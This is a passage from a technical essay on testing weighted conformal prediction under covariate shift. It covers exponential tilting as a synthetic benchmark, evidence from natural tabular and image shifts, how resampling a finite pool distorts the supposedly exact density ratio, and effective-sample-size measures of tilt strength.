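Tibshirani and colleagues also applied the estimated weights to the unshifted test set. The true ratio there is 1 for every input, so any variation in the estimated weights is error. Logistic-regression weights gave almost the same coverage and interval lengths as no weights at all. Random-forest weights made both slightly more variable, because the forest's estimates were further from constant. This test of a ratio estimator is easy to run, and it also shows how much correcting for a shift that isn't there would degrade the intervals.

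### The true ratio as a benchmark for new methods

Later authors reused the design, often with the same data and the same β, so their results do not independently confirm that weighting works. The results are more useful as examples of what a known ratio can help establish.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, used exponential tilting to compare their method, MVP, with weighted conformal prediction in the setting that weighted conformal prediction was designed for. MVP makes one prediction at a time. After each true outcome is revealed, it uses its record of past coverage to choose the next threshold. Its coverage guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the data, and also within groups of inputs that the user specifies.

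Both methods received the true density ratio, w. Weighted conformal prediction used it to weight the calibration errors, while MVP ran on calibration points resampled with probabilities proportional to w. Over 500 trials, MVP's coverage was more concentrated around 90% than that of weighted conformal prediction, and its intervals were of comparable width.

The known ratio makes this comparison fairer than on a natural shift, because a bad estimate of w can't hurt either method. MVP still has more information, though, because it can use the outcomes of earlier test points to correct its threshold, while weighted conformal prediction uses only the calibration outcomes. Some of MVP's tighter coverage probably comes from this feedback. A user who won't learn the outcomes until much later, such as a clinic predicting five-year survival, shouldn't expect the same gain.

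In their synthetic task, Correia and Louizos instead used the true ratio to check weights learned through optimal transport, which measures how far one distribution must move to match another.

*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) also uses the airfoil data. The task is to flag cases of interest one by one while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cases that are false alarms. With a limit of 30%, the paper's best procedure had a false discovery rate of 22.8% and found 68.4% of the cases of interest. SAFFRON, an established procedure, had a rate of 5.0% and found 13.6%. These results compare testing procedures, not true weights with estimated ones, so they don't isolate any of the three causes.

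### Checking a conjecture about the true ratio

Jonkers and colleagues extended weighted conformal prediction from intervals to whole predictive distributions, which give a probability for every range of outcomes. Such a distribution is calibrated if the percentile at which the true outcome lands is uniformly distributed, so that 10% of outcomes fall below the 10th percentile, 20% below the 20th, and so on. They conjectured that the distributions are calibrated under covariate shift when w is the true ratio, and left the proof for future work.

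An experiment with estimated weights could not have tested this conjecture, because a failure might have come from errors in the estimates. The experiments therefore used the airfoil tilt and a simulated dataset with its own log-linear density ratio, with 1,000 trials on each. The percentiles looked uniform with the true weights and clearly non-uniform without them. The 80% intervals from the weighted distributions also had the intended average coverage, while the unweighted intervals covered well under 80% on average.

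For a model fitted on separate data, the conjecture follows from the proof behind weighted conformal prediction, in which the test error behaves like a draw from the weighted list of errors. If we add the weights of all smaller errors to a uniformly random fraction of the weight at the test error, the sum is exactly uniform, as it is for a draw from any discrete distribution treated this way. Hu and Lei had already stated this as a lemma in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (2020). So for the version that Jonkers and colleagues ran, the experiment is better read as a check of their software than as evidence on an open question. The check is still useful because they released the software for others to use.

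### A null hypothesis known to be true

Hu and Lei needed the lemma for a test of whether Y given X is the same in two samples. Their null hypothesis is that the samples differ only by a covariate shift. The test splits the source data into batches of m points and pairs each batch with one target point. It then computes the target point's weighted rank within its batch, using a score meant to detect changes in Y given X. If the null hypothesis is true and the weights are right, the ranks are uniform with mean 1/2. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the average rank over the K batches is too far below 1/2.

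Anyone proposing such a test has to show that it rarely rejects a true null hypothesis, which requires data where the null is certainly true. In one simulation, Hu and Lei drew five source inputs from independent standard normal distributions and moved the target means to (1, 1, −1, −1, 0). As the previous section showed, a Gaussian shift like this is an exponential tilt. They ran the test with both true and estimated ratios. At a 5% significance level, with 5,000 target points and m = 50, the results over 1,000 repetitions were:

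| Classifier | Error in the estimated weights | Rejections with the true ratio | Rejections with the estimated ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.046 | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| Logistic regression with quadratic terms | 0.063 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Neural network | 0.130 | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Random forest | 0.494 | 5.6% | 100% |

The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated normalised weights in a batch, so 0.494 means that the forest assigned about a quarter of the total weight to the wrong points. The test wrongly detected a change in Y given X every time it used the forest's estimated ratio, but it worked as intended with the true ratio. The fault therefore lay in the estimated ratio, not in the score or the theory.

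More data made the problem worse. With 200 target points, the test rejected only 21.5% of the time, even though the forest's error was larger, at 0.669. The number of batches, K, grew from 38 to 588 between the two settings, and a larger K makes the test more sensitive to any departure from uniform ranks, including one that bad weights cause. Hu and Lei's theory therefore requires the error in the estimated ratio to shrink faster than 1/√K. The forest's error fell by only about a quarter while √K almost quadrupled.

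The forest failed here, but in the airfoil experiment of Tibshirani and colleagues its weights gave the same average coverage as those from logistic regression. The two experiments differ in data and sample size, and also in what they measure. Average coverage can stay near 90% when errors in the weights cancel or make the intervals too long, whereas small errors in the same direction add up in Hu and Lei's test. Good average coverage is therefore weak evidence that an estimated ratio is accurate enough for other purposes.

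Hu and Lei also applied the airfoil tilt with the original β. With estimated ratios, they found rejection rates between 4.8% and 7.4%, which they describe as close to the nominal 5%. For m = 5 and m = 10, all the rates were between 6.7% and 7.4%. With 1,000 trials, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the excess. Error in the estimated ratio is an obvious possible cause, and repeating the test with the true ratio would show whether it was responsible. They had the true weights, but on these data they used them only to measure the estimation error.

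Hu and Lei then split the airfoil data by air speed, putting most of the slower recordings in one sample and most of the faster ones in the other, and removed air speed from the inputs. With this split, no one knows the true density ratio or whether the null hypothesis holds. The median p-value was 0.003 or lower for every batch size with logistic-regression weights, but between 0.29 and 0.50 with neural-network weights. They trusted the neural network more because it was better at telling the two sets of inputs apart.

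That may be the wrong choice. If air speed affects the noise in ways that the other four inputs don't capture, splitting the data on air speed and then removing it changes the distribution of Y given X. Logistic regression would then have led to the correct conclusion despite its poor weights. With a known ratio, Hu and Lei could have removed estimation error from the comparison, but here they had only classification error, which doesn't show which answer is right.

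## The case for testing on shifts that occurred in the world

A hospital will use a prediction method on next year's patients or on patients from another region, whereas exponential tilting tests the method on a reweighted copy of the calibration data. Tilting holds the distribution of Y given X fixed, but changes of time and place often alter it. A method that passes every tilted test can therefore still fail on the hospital's new patients.

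Most researchers whose work supports this argument seldom mention exponential tilting. They criticise the covariate shift assumption, or synthetic shifts in general. Their criticism of the assumption carries over easily to tilting, because every tilt on the inputs satisfies the assumption. Findings about synthetic image corruptions carry over less well, because corruptions and tilts have little in common.

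### How a missing variable changes Y given X

Y given X can change even when the process behind the outcomes is the same everywhere. Suppose hospitals predict the length of a patient's stay from age and diagnosis, but don't record who lives alone. At any given age and diagnosis, patients who live with someone stay four days on average, and patients who live alone stay eight because the hospital has to arrange care at home. The prediction interval misses 5% of the first group and 25% of the second. All of this is true at both hospitals, and only the mix of the two groups differs:

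| | Lives with someone | Lives alone | Mean stay | Outside the interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean stay | 4 days | 8 days | | |
| Outside the interval | 5% | 25% | | |
| Share at the source hospital | 75% | 25% | 5 days | 10% |
| Share at the target hospital | 40% | 60% | 6.4 days | 17% |

Coverage falls from 90% to 83%. If the two hospitals have the same mix of ages and diagnoses, an analyst who compared their inputs would find no difference, and the true density ratio is 1 for every patient. Weighted conformal prediction with oracle weights is then the same as the unweighted method, so its coverage also falls to 83%.

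In general, if U is the missing variable and u one of its values,

q(y|x) = Σ_u p(y|x,u) q(u|x).

The first factor in the sum is the stable process, and the second is the mix of hidden groups among people with the same recorded inputs. If that mix changes, the distribution of Y given X usually changes too.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that such hidden variables are common in tabular data and usually affect both the inputs and the outcome. A change in U then changes both the distribution of X and the distribution of Y given X. In one of their simulations, several environments differ in the average value of U. The outcome rises with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data predicts that it falls with X. Adding a variable that carried information about U improved predictions in new environments.

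If the hospitals record the missing variable, living arrangements, the change becomes a covariate shift, with weights of 0.40/0.75 = 0.53 for patients who live with someone and 0.60/0.25 = 2.4 for those who live alone. Adding variables makes the covariate shift assumption more plausible, but it also makes the weights less reliable, because the density ratio gets harder to estimate as the number of inputs grows.

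Adding a missing variable as an input doesn't always help, even when the analyst knows which variable is missing. Reddy and colleagues mention food stamps, whose eligibility rules differ by US state. If the source data come from one state and the target is another, adding the state as an input doesn't help, because the source contains nobody from the target state and so no finite density ratio exists.

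### How much of the loss comes from Y given X

With outcomes from the target, researchers can split a loss of performance into a covariate part and a conditional part. Let L_P(x) be the model's average loss at input x under the source distribution of Y given X, and L_Q(x) the same under the target distribution. Then

E_Q[L_Q(X)] − E_P[L_P(X)] = (E_Q[L_P(X)] − E_P[L_P(X)]) + E_Q[L_Q(X) − L_P(X)].

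Weighting can correct only the covariate part, which is the bracketed difference. The last term is the conditional part. In the MRI example with the stricter diagnostic criterion, the covariate part is 11 − 20 = −9 percentage points and the conditional part is about 25 − 11 = 14. Correcting only for the inputs would move the estimated error rate from 20% to 11%, further from the true 25%.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used 86,000 model configurations to study natural shifts between places, periods and demographic groups in five tabular datasets. Performance fell significantly in 169 pairs of source and target, and in 80% of these the main cause was a change in Y given X. They also point out that existing benchmarks implicitly focus on covariate shifts, and that earlier findings about which algorithms do well can fail to hold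 when Y given X changes.

The 80% is a share of pairs, not of the lost performance, and it excludes pairs in which performance held up. A user therefore can't infer from it how often to expect a serious conditional shift.

In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used US census data to predict whether a person has an income above $50,000, has moved house, or has public health insurance. They trained models on one state and tested them on another. Pairing each of 51 sources with 50 targets gives 2,550 pairs per task and 7,650 in total.

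To measure the conditional part, they used DISDE, which compares losses at inputs that are common in both source and target. It avoids other inputs because L_P(x) can't be estimated well where the source has hardly any data. But finding the shared inputs also requires estimated weights, so an error in those weights can move some of the loss from one part to the other.

Zeng and colleagues also measured how much the models improved with further training on a few outcomes from the target state. The models were small neural networks whose input was a language model's numerical encoding of each person's record. On the insurance task, training on 32 labelled people from the target state improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 pairs. The average gain was 5.4 points over the worst 500 pairs, which leaves an average of only about 0.2 points for the other 2,050.

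Most of the benefit of target outcomes came from about a fifth of the pairs. This is consistent with many moves between states barely changing the distribution of Y given X and a minority changing it a lot, although 32 people may also be too few to correct a moderate change. The 7,650 pairs are also not independent, because they reuse the same states in three tasks from one census survey.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, cover a wider range of subjects, with 15 tasks from health care, finance, education and public policy. They describe real shifts as almost always "an unknown mixture" of changes in the inputs, the outcome frequencies and Y given X. A well-tuned standard model lost as little as 1.25 percentage points of accuracy when predicting income in a different region, and as much as 34.5 points when predicting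 students' next answers at different schools. They tested 19 methods, including several designed to withstand shifts, and none was consistently better than the standard models.

This range doesn't show how often natural shifts reduce accuracy, because Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant drop. It also doesn't show how much of each drop came from a change in Y given X. Accuracy on the source and the change in outcome frequencies together explained 99% of the variance in accuracy on the target, but this doesn't isolate changes in Y given X, because a pure covariate shift can also change outcome frequencies.

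Some of the tasks are also less natural than the name suggests. One task is to predict high blood pressure, with source and target split by body mass index. Another is to predict repayment of home equity loans, with the data split by an outside estimate of risk. These splits are more like Hu and Lei's division of the airfoil data by air speed than like a change that occurred while a model was in use. If the inputs still include the variable used to make the split, or a close substitute, the target may contain input values that the source lacks, in which case weighting can't work.

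Above all, these studies measured accuracy or loss, and as the pandemic-era tasks showed, coverage can collapse even while accuracy rises.

### Synthetic and natural shifts in images

Doubts about synthetic tests go back further in image recognition. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as noise and simulated weather, often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs. Most techniques meant to make models robust gave no benefit on the natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data helped in several cases, but much of the gap in accuracy between the original test and the natural shifts remained.

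A year later, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real uses, including tissue slides from new hospitals and wildlife photographs from new camera sites. Models did substantially worse on these shifts than on data like their training data, and existing methods for handling shifts didn't close the gap. Since then, specialised training methods have not clearly outperformed ordinary training on pooled data. In 2025, Reddy and colleagues described ordinary training as often competitive with them across various real applications.

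These results are a reason to distrust synthetic tests that have not been compared with natural shifts, but they are weak evidence against tilting. A model can learn to ignore artificial noise without learning anything about new hospitals. Tilting adds no such artificial feature, because every tilted test point is a real observation with its real outcome.

A tilt may be a better model of natural shifts for images than for tables. Zeng and colleagues argue that most shifts in computer vision are covariate shifts, because people label images consistently, so a photograph of a dog gets the same label in any country. A census record leaves out much of what determines a person's income, so a change in a hidden variable can more easily alter the relationship between the record and income.

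### Intervals in replicated experiments

Replication projects in the social sciences offer unusually many natural shifts, because many sites run the same experiment on different people. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Beyond reweighting*, used two such projects to examine whether correcting for observed differences between people is enough to generalize a result from one site to another. An earlier version (2024) describes the data as 680 studies at 65 sites, on 25 hypotheses.

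If the covariate shift assumption held, 95% intervals that correct for the observed covariates should contain the target result about 95% of the time. They contained it less often than that, and in some cases less often than intervals with no correction. The MRI example shows how this can happen. Its covariate and conditional parts have opposite signs, so removing only the covariate part makes the estimate worse.

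This is direct evidence about intervals on natural shifts, but the intervals are for average effects rather than individual outcomes, and a small conditional shift can reduce their coverage much more. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and their mean, given the inputs, is 0.2 higher at the target site. With 400 people at the source site, the 95% interval for the mean extends about 0.1 either side of the estimate and contains the target mean only about 2% of the time. A 95% interval for one person's outcome extends about 1.96 either side, and if outcomes are normally distributed, its coverage falls only to about 94.5%.

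Jin and colleagues also found that the shift in observed covariates helps predict the conditional shift. On a standardised scale, the conditional shift was often smaller than the covariate shift. An analyst could therefore widen intervals according to how far the covariates have shifted, without needing any outcomes from the target. It is still unclear whether the pattern holds outside social science experiments.

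The same finding suggests that strong tilts are poor imitations of real change. A strong tilt changes the distribution of the inputs a lot but leaves the distribution of Y given X unchanged. If shifts in the two distributions tend to grow together, large shifts in the inputs alone should be rare.

### Weighted conformal prediction on natural shifts

In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren (2024) tested weighted conformal prediction on two natural shifts, with a coverage target of 80% and 100 random splits of the data in each case.

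In the first, they calibrated on census data from New York and predicted whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000. Each run used 2,000 people from each state. Weighted conformal prediction covered less than 80% of the outcomes, although it came closer than the unweighted method.

The second shift was between a study of how people share COVID-19 headlines and its replication. The original had 856 participants and the replication had 1,583. The task was to predict how willing a participant was to share the headlines. Weighting helped again, but only slightly this time, and coverage again stayed below 80%.

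They also created the missing-variable problem on purpose. They took data on students who did or didn't receive a psychological intervention, generated outcomes from a model, and predicted the outcomes the untreated students would have had with treatment. They then hid two of the ten input variables. Both the weighted and the unweighted method fell short of 80%.

Ai and Ren weight for the covariate shift, then raise the quantile to allow for a limited conditional shift. The user chooses the limit, ρ, which bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and source distributions of Y given X. For a 90% target and ρ = 0.01, the method takes the 93.7% quantile of the weighted errors instead of the 90% quantile. With ρ = 0, it is ordinary weighted conformal prediction.

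One of their simulations shows how much the choice of test matters when comparing the two methods. It moves the means of two out of 50 independent Gaussian inputs, which is an exponential tilt. It also makes noise values beyond 1.86 standard deviations 1.59 times as likely and all others 0.96 times as likely, which is a conditional shift with a divergence of about 0.01. With a perfect regression, the true density ratio and plenty of calibration data, the normal distribution gives these coverages:

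| Method | Interval half-width | Tilt alone | Tilt and conditional shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 1.645 | 90% | 86% |
| Ai and Ren's method, ρ = 0.01 | 1.86 | 94% | 90% |

Ai and Ren's method is the only one of the two that reaches 90% coverage when the conditional shift is added to the tilt. A researcher who tested only on tilted inputs would choose the other method, because on the tilt alone Ai and Ren's intervals are 13% wider than they need to be.

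On the natural shifts, Ai and Ren's method had roughly the intended coverage for a wide range of ρ. A user still has to choose ρ, and the target inputs contain no information about it. Ai and Ren suggest estimating it from a small number of target outcomes, or computing the intervals for several values and weighing the added protection against the added width. An earlier method that guards against every joint change of a given size is not a good substitute, because it often gave intervals of infinite length in their simulation.

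A defender of tilted tests can fairly object that the true density ratio between New York and South Dakota is unknown, so the coverage shortfall shows that weighted conformal prediction failed there but not why. Ai and Ren had to estimate the ratio from nine features, which became 76 input columns after encoding, and a poor estimate could lower coverage even if the distribution of Y given X were the same in both states. Liu and colleagues had found both covariate shift and conditional shift between the two states, so the conditional shift probably contributed, but nobody has measured how much of the missing coverage it accounts for.

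To help determine whether error in the estimated ratio explains the shortfall in South Dakota, researchers could tilt held-out New York data until its average inputs match South Dakota's, then estimate the ratio with the same classifier and the same number of people. If coverage reached 80% on the tilted data, that explanation would be less likely, though still possible if the real ratio between the states is harder to learn than a tilt's.

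## Whether the ratio stays exact when data are resampled

The proposed check on the New York data is informative only if the tilted test set follows the stated tilt. It does when the tilt is applied to a whole population, but researchers usually draw the test set from a finite pool, picking points with probabilities proportional to v(x) = exp(β·x). Whether the ratio is then still "known exactly" depends on which distribution we treat as the source.

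### The pool as the whole population

Suppose the source is the pool itself, so that each of its m points has probability 1/m. If we draw point i with probability v(x_i) divided by the sum of all m weights, the density ratio is

w(x_i) = v(x_i) / (average of v over the pool).

We can compute every term on the right, so the ratio is exact. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, normalises the ratio this way for tilted data on wine, abalone, concrete and a power plant. The paper's guarantees require the largest value of the normalised ratio and the average of its square. Knowing the function v is not enough to determine such averages, as Pournaderi points out, but on a finite pool we can compute them as simple sums.

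For the coverage theorem to hold exactly, the calibration points must also be drawn from this pool, independently and with replacement. The same record can then appear in both calibration and testing, which is valid because the pool is the whole population. We can compute coverage on the target without drawing a test set, by adding up the target probabilities of the pool points whose outcomes fall inside their prediction sets. The result is exact only for these 4,997 wines.

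### The pool as a sample

Tibshirani and colleagues instead treat the calibration and test data as draws from one underlying distribution, and use exp(β·x) as the density ratio between the shifted test set and the calibration set. The ratio is then only approximate.

Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the weights are 1 and 3. The true target share of 1s is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. With a pool of two points, there are three cases:

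| Pool | Probability of this pool | Chance of drawing a 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two 0s | 1/4 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Two 1s | 1/4 | 1 |

The average chance of drawing a 1 is 0.625, well short of 0.75.

This may seem puzzling, since weighted conformal prediction ignores constant factors in the weights. But the sum of the pool's weights is not a constant. It varies from pool to pool, and a heavily weighted point increases the sum by which we divide its own weight. Averaged over pools, the ratio that the test points actually follow is

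v(x) · E[m / (v(x) + V)],

where V is the sum of the other m − 1 weights. The expectation is smaller for larger v(x), so heavily weighted inputs appear less often than the tilt promises. The distribution of Y given X is still unaffected.

For large pools we can calculate the size of the error. Let h be the quantity we want to average and θ its true average under the target. With w normalised to average 1 under the source, the weighted average over the pool misses θ by D/S, where

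S = (1/m) Σ w(X_i) and D = (1/m) Σ w(X_i)(h_i − θ).

S averages 1 and D averages 0, but D/S doesn't average 0 if the two are correlated. Near S = 1, 1/S is about 2 − S, so

E[D/S] ≈ −E[D(S − 1)]

= −E_P[w(X)²(h − θ)] / m

= −Cov_Q(w(X), h) / m.

In the example, the covariance is 0.1875, so the share of 1s is too low by about 0.19/m. The share averages 0.730 for a pool of 10 and 0.7498 for a pool of 751, the size in the airfoil experiment.

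The same formula also gives a bound on the error in average coverage. If h is 1 for a covered outcome and 0 otherwise, the covariance cannot exceed the average of w under the target, which equals E_P[w(X)²]. For a large pool, the effective sample size is m/E_P[w(X)²], so the error is at most about 1 divided by that size.

Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) tuned their tilts in *JAWS* so that 200 training points had an effective sample size of about 50. With such a tilt, a pool of 751 has an effective sample size of about 188, and the error is at most about half a percentage point. The original airfoil tilt is somewhat stronger, with coefficients of 1 instead of 0.85, so its limit is somewhat higher, but still small compared with the eight points of coverage that the unweighted method lost there.

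These figures are averages over many pools, and a single pool can be much further off. In the example, the tilted share of 1s varies between pools with a standard deviation of about 0.375/√m. For a pool of 100, this is 3.8 percentage points, while the average error is 0.19 points. A researcher who tilts one pool once may therefore test on a target noticeably different from the stated one. Using a new random split in every trial averages out much of this variation.

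### When a few points carry most of the weight

The approximation breaks down when the effective sample size of the pool is small. Suppose we tilt a standard normal input with β = 4, so that the true target has mean 4. Only about 1 source value in 32,000 exceeds 4, so about 97% of pools of 1,000 points contain no such value. Every test input drawn from those pools lies below the true target's mean, however we weight the points.

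Resampling can also miss a rare group entirely, which is a less visible problem. Pournaderi gives the example of a subgroup that is 0.05% of the source but about 1% of the target, with a density ratio of about 21. In pools of 1,000, the subgroup's average share of the resampled test set is too low by only 0.02 percentage points. But 61% of these pools contain nobody from the subgroup, so if prediction sets fail for it, most single-pool tests cannot detect the failure.

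### Drawing with replacement

Drawing with replacement, as in the airfoil experiment, keeps the probabilities the same for every draw. But heavily weighted points can be drawn several times, and the repeats add no new outcomes.

The measured coverage contains noise from which points entered the pool and further noise from which of them we drew. If a point's weight tells us little about whether its prediction set covers the outcome, n draws from a pool with effective sample size e are worth about

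1 / (1/n + 1/e)

independent test points. With n = 188 and e = 188, the test set is worth about 94 points. At 90% coverage, its sampling noise is about 3.1 percentage points, instead of the 2.2 points for 188 independent recordings. This adds to the spread of coverage across trials, so it is another reason not to attribute all of the spread in the airfoil experiment to the calibration weights.

We can avoid part of this noise by computing coverage on the whole pool, with each point weighted by v(x), instead of drawing a test set. This weighted coverage has the same average as coverage on a resampled test set, and its effective sample size in this case is about 188. It still has the error from the random normaliser, and it doesn't help if a method needs an actual test set, for example to estimate the ratio with a classifier.

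Duplicates may distort that estimate. A random forest treats several copies of one recording as a region that contains only target inputs. This could be part of why the forest in the airfoil experiment sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, although a forest can do that without duplicates.

### Drawing without replacement

Sampling without replacement prevents duplicates but weakens the tilt, because the heavily weighted points tend to be drawn first and later draws come mostly from points with lower weights. If we draw the entire pool, there is no shift.

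For a large pool in the 0-or-1 example, we can calculate the result by imagining that each point leaves the pool at a random time, at a rate equal to its weight. A point with weight v has left by time t with probability 1 − exp(−tv). If u = exp(−t), the undrawn share of the pool is (u + u³)/2. When we have drawn half the pool, u + u³ = 1, so u is about 0.68. The share of 1s among the drawn points is (1 − u³)/[(1 − u) + (1 − u³)], which is also about 0.68.

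| Part of the pool drawn | Share of 1s in the test set |
| --- | --- |
| Very small | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

If we draw 50% of the pool, a 1 is only about 2.1 times as likely as a 0 to enter the test set, although the stated ratio is 3. Drawing the same fraction of a larger pool doesn't remove this error. The true ratio is proportional to 1 − exp(−tv(x)), so a researcher who has already drawn such a test set from a large pool can correct the oracle weights.

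This affects how to interpret *JAWS*, whose test sets contain half of the points left after training. The paper's description of the sampling gives the weights and the size of the test sets, but not whether a point could be drawn twice. For a Gaussian input and a tilt that cuts the effective sample size to a quarter, drawing half of a large pool without replacement would move the mean by about 0.57 standard deviations instead of the intended 1.18. If the test sets were drawn this way, the tested shifts were much milder than the stated ones, and the "oracle" weights were wrong.

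Readers can check the published code to see whether it samples with replacement. Anyone who translates the code into another language should check again, because by default R's `sample` function draws without replacement and NumPy's `random.choice` draws with replacement.

### Rejection sampling and direct simulation

Rejection sampling, which we used in the three-point example, gives the exact ratio without duplicates. If v(x) never exceeds a known bound B, we keep each pool point independently with probability v(x)/B. In the 0-or-1 example, we keep every 1 and keep each 0 with probability 1/3. Because each decision depends only on the point itself, there is no random normaliser, and the points we keep are independent draws from the tilted population, whatever the size of the pool.

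The bound on the weights must hold for the whole population. The largest weight in the pool is not a safe substitute because, as Pournaderi warns, it isn't guaranteed to be the true maximum. In the pool of two, if both points are 0s, using the observed maximum would always keep both, although each should be kept only a third of the time.

Rejection sampling also discards most points when the tilt is strong. On average it keeps m/B points when v is normalised to average 1. In Pournaderi's simulation with five inputs uniform between −1 and 1, a coefficient of 2 on the first input gives B = 4.07, so about a quarter of the source draws are kept. For the original tilt of the wine data, the largest ratio in the pool is 57.6. Even if that were a valid bound, only about 87 of the 4,997 wines would be kept, and going through the pool again to collect more would produce duplicates.

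If the inputs have no known limits, we can choose a cap B and define the target by min(exp(β·x), B). The target is then no longer a pure exponential tilt, but its density ratio is known up to a constant, and rejection sampling follows it exactly. Pournaderi uses the same cap in a prediction method, where it introduces an error because the target is already fixed. In a test we choose the target, so the cap introduces no error as long as we give the capped weights to the method being tested.

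If the inputs in a simulation are Gaussian, we don't need to resample, because we can draw target inputs directly from N(μ + Σβ, Σ) and generate their outcomes from the same model as in the source. The ratio is exact and we can have as many distinct test points as we like, but the outcomes are only as realistic as the model that generates them.

### A procedure for real data

To test a method on the tilted population, with oracle weights that are correct:

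1. Split the data at random into separate parts for fitting the model, for calibration and for the pool. If the pool were the calibration set, at least 90% of its target weight would lie at or below the weighted 90% threshold by construction, so a test of average coverage with oracle weights could not fail.
2. Choose β, the scaling of the inputs and the cap B without looking at the calibration data or the pool. The fitting data can guide all three choices.
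3. Set v(x) = min(exp(β·x), B) and go through the pool once, keeping each point with probability v(x)/B.
4. Use the same capped v(x) as the oracle weight for the calibration and test points.
5. If too few points survive, weaken the tilt, lower the cap or enlarge the pool. Otherwise, compute the weighted coverage over the whole pool, report the pool's effective sample size, and call the ratio approximate.
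6. Repeat from a new random split, and report both the average coverage and its spread.

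## How strong a tilt is and whether it makes prediction harder

Choosing a larger β makes the weights more unequal, so the calibration data carry less information about the target. It also moves the test set towards some inputs and away from others, which may or may not lower the coverage of a method that ignores the shift. A tilt can therefore have little or no effect on an unweighted method's coverage and still leave a weighted method with much less information from the calibration data.

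### How much information weighting loses

The usual measure of lost information is the effective sample size. For weights w_1, …, w_n, it is

n̂ = (w_1 + … + w_n)² / (w_1² + … + w_n²).

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If n independent quantities all have variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ²/n̂, the same as a plain average of n̂ of them. Equal weights give n̂ = n. In the earlier worked example, six calibration points had weight 1 and three had weight 4, so n̂ = 18²/54 = 6. The nine weighted points were therefore equivalent to six equally weighted ones.

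In a large sample, the share of the data that survives weighting settles down to

n̂/n ≈ 1 / E_P[w(X)²],

with w normalised to average 1 under the source. This retained share is a simple function of the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far w is from being constant:

χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(w(X) − 1)²] = E_P[w(X)²] − 1.

So the retained share is 1/(1 + χ²). With no shift, χ² is 0 and all the information survives.

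A cruder measure is the largest value of the ratio, B. Since E_P[w²] = E_Q[w], which can't exceed B, the retained share is at least 1/B. It can be much higher. For an input uniform between −1 and 1 and a coefficient of 2, B is 4.07, so the lower bound is 25%, but the actual share is 48%.

B, the largest density ratio, matters more for infinite prediction sets. At a 90% target, a test point gets an infinite set when its weight exceeds a ninth of the total calibration weight. That total is about n, so avoiding infinite sets takes roughly 9B calibration points. This is about 37 for the uniform input and about 520 for the earlier wine tilt, whose largest ratio was 57.6. A Gaussian tilt has no largest ratio, so no number of calibration points rules out infinite sets.

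### The retained share for a Gaussian

For any exponential tilt,

E_P[w(X)²] = E_P[exp(2β·X)] / M(β)² = M(2β) / M(β)².

If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, M(β) = exp(‖β‖²/2), where ‖β‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. Then

E_P[w(X)²] = exp(2‖β‖²) / exp(‖β‖²) = exp(‖β‖²),

and the retained share is exp(−‖β‖²). The table applies this to three tilts. Each coefficient is also the distance by which the mean of its input moves, in standard deviations.

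| Tilt | ‖β‖² | Retained share | Calibration points needed to be worth 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| β = (−1, 0.5, −0.25, −0.1) | 1.32 | 27% | 375 |
| One input moves by 2 | 4 | 1.8% | 5,460 |
| 100 inputs move by 0.3 each | 9 | 0.012% | 810,000 |

The last tilt retains only about 0.01% of the information, although it looks the mildest when each input is checked separately. Shifting a single input by 0.3 standard deviations retains 91% of the information. Because the 100 inputs are independent, their shares multiply, so the total share retained is 0.91 to the power of 100.

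A benchmark that tilts only one or two inputs doesn't show this difficulty. It can tilt two columns and retain a comfortable 27%, whether the dataset has four columns or 100. But when a hospital moves to a new region, ages, diagnoses, test results and prescriptions may all change a little.

Correlations between inputs can greatly raise or lower the share retained after many small shifts. For Gaussian inputs with covariance Σ, the retained share is exp(−βᵀΣβ), where βᵀΣβ is the variance of β·X under the source. Suppose every pair of the 100 inputs has a correlation of 0.5. If all the means rise by 0.3, the retained share is 84%, because the inputs often rise together in the source too. If half of them rise by 0.3 and half fall by 0.3, the share is about 0.0000015%, because such combinations are very rare in the source. Judging how strong a change is therefore requires knowing the correlations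 as well as the shift in each input.

The sample formula for n̂ also overestimates the effective sample size under very strong tilts. With 1,000 calibration points and the 100-input tilt in the table, the population formula gives 0.12, but the sample formula can never give less than 1. The inputs with the largest weights are so rare that the sample usually contains none of them, so n̂ leaves out their weights.

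### How much an unweighted method loses

None of these measures involves the outcomes or the model, so they can't tell us whether an unweighted method will lose coverage. For that, take any rule for making prediction sets that is fixed before the test points arrive. Let A equal 1 if the set contains the outcome and 0 otherwise. Then

coverage under Q − coverage under P = E_P[w(X)A] − E_P[A]

= E_P[w(X)A] − E_P[w(X)] E_P[A]

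= Cov_P(w(X), A).

The first line uses the reweighting identity, and the second uses the fact that w averages 1 under the source. So the change in coverage is the covariance under the source between an input's weight and whether the rule covers its outcome. Coverage falls if the tilt favours inputs that the rule covers less often, and rises in the opposite case.

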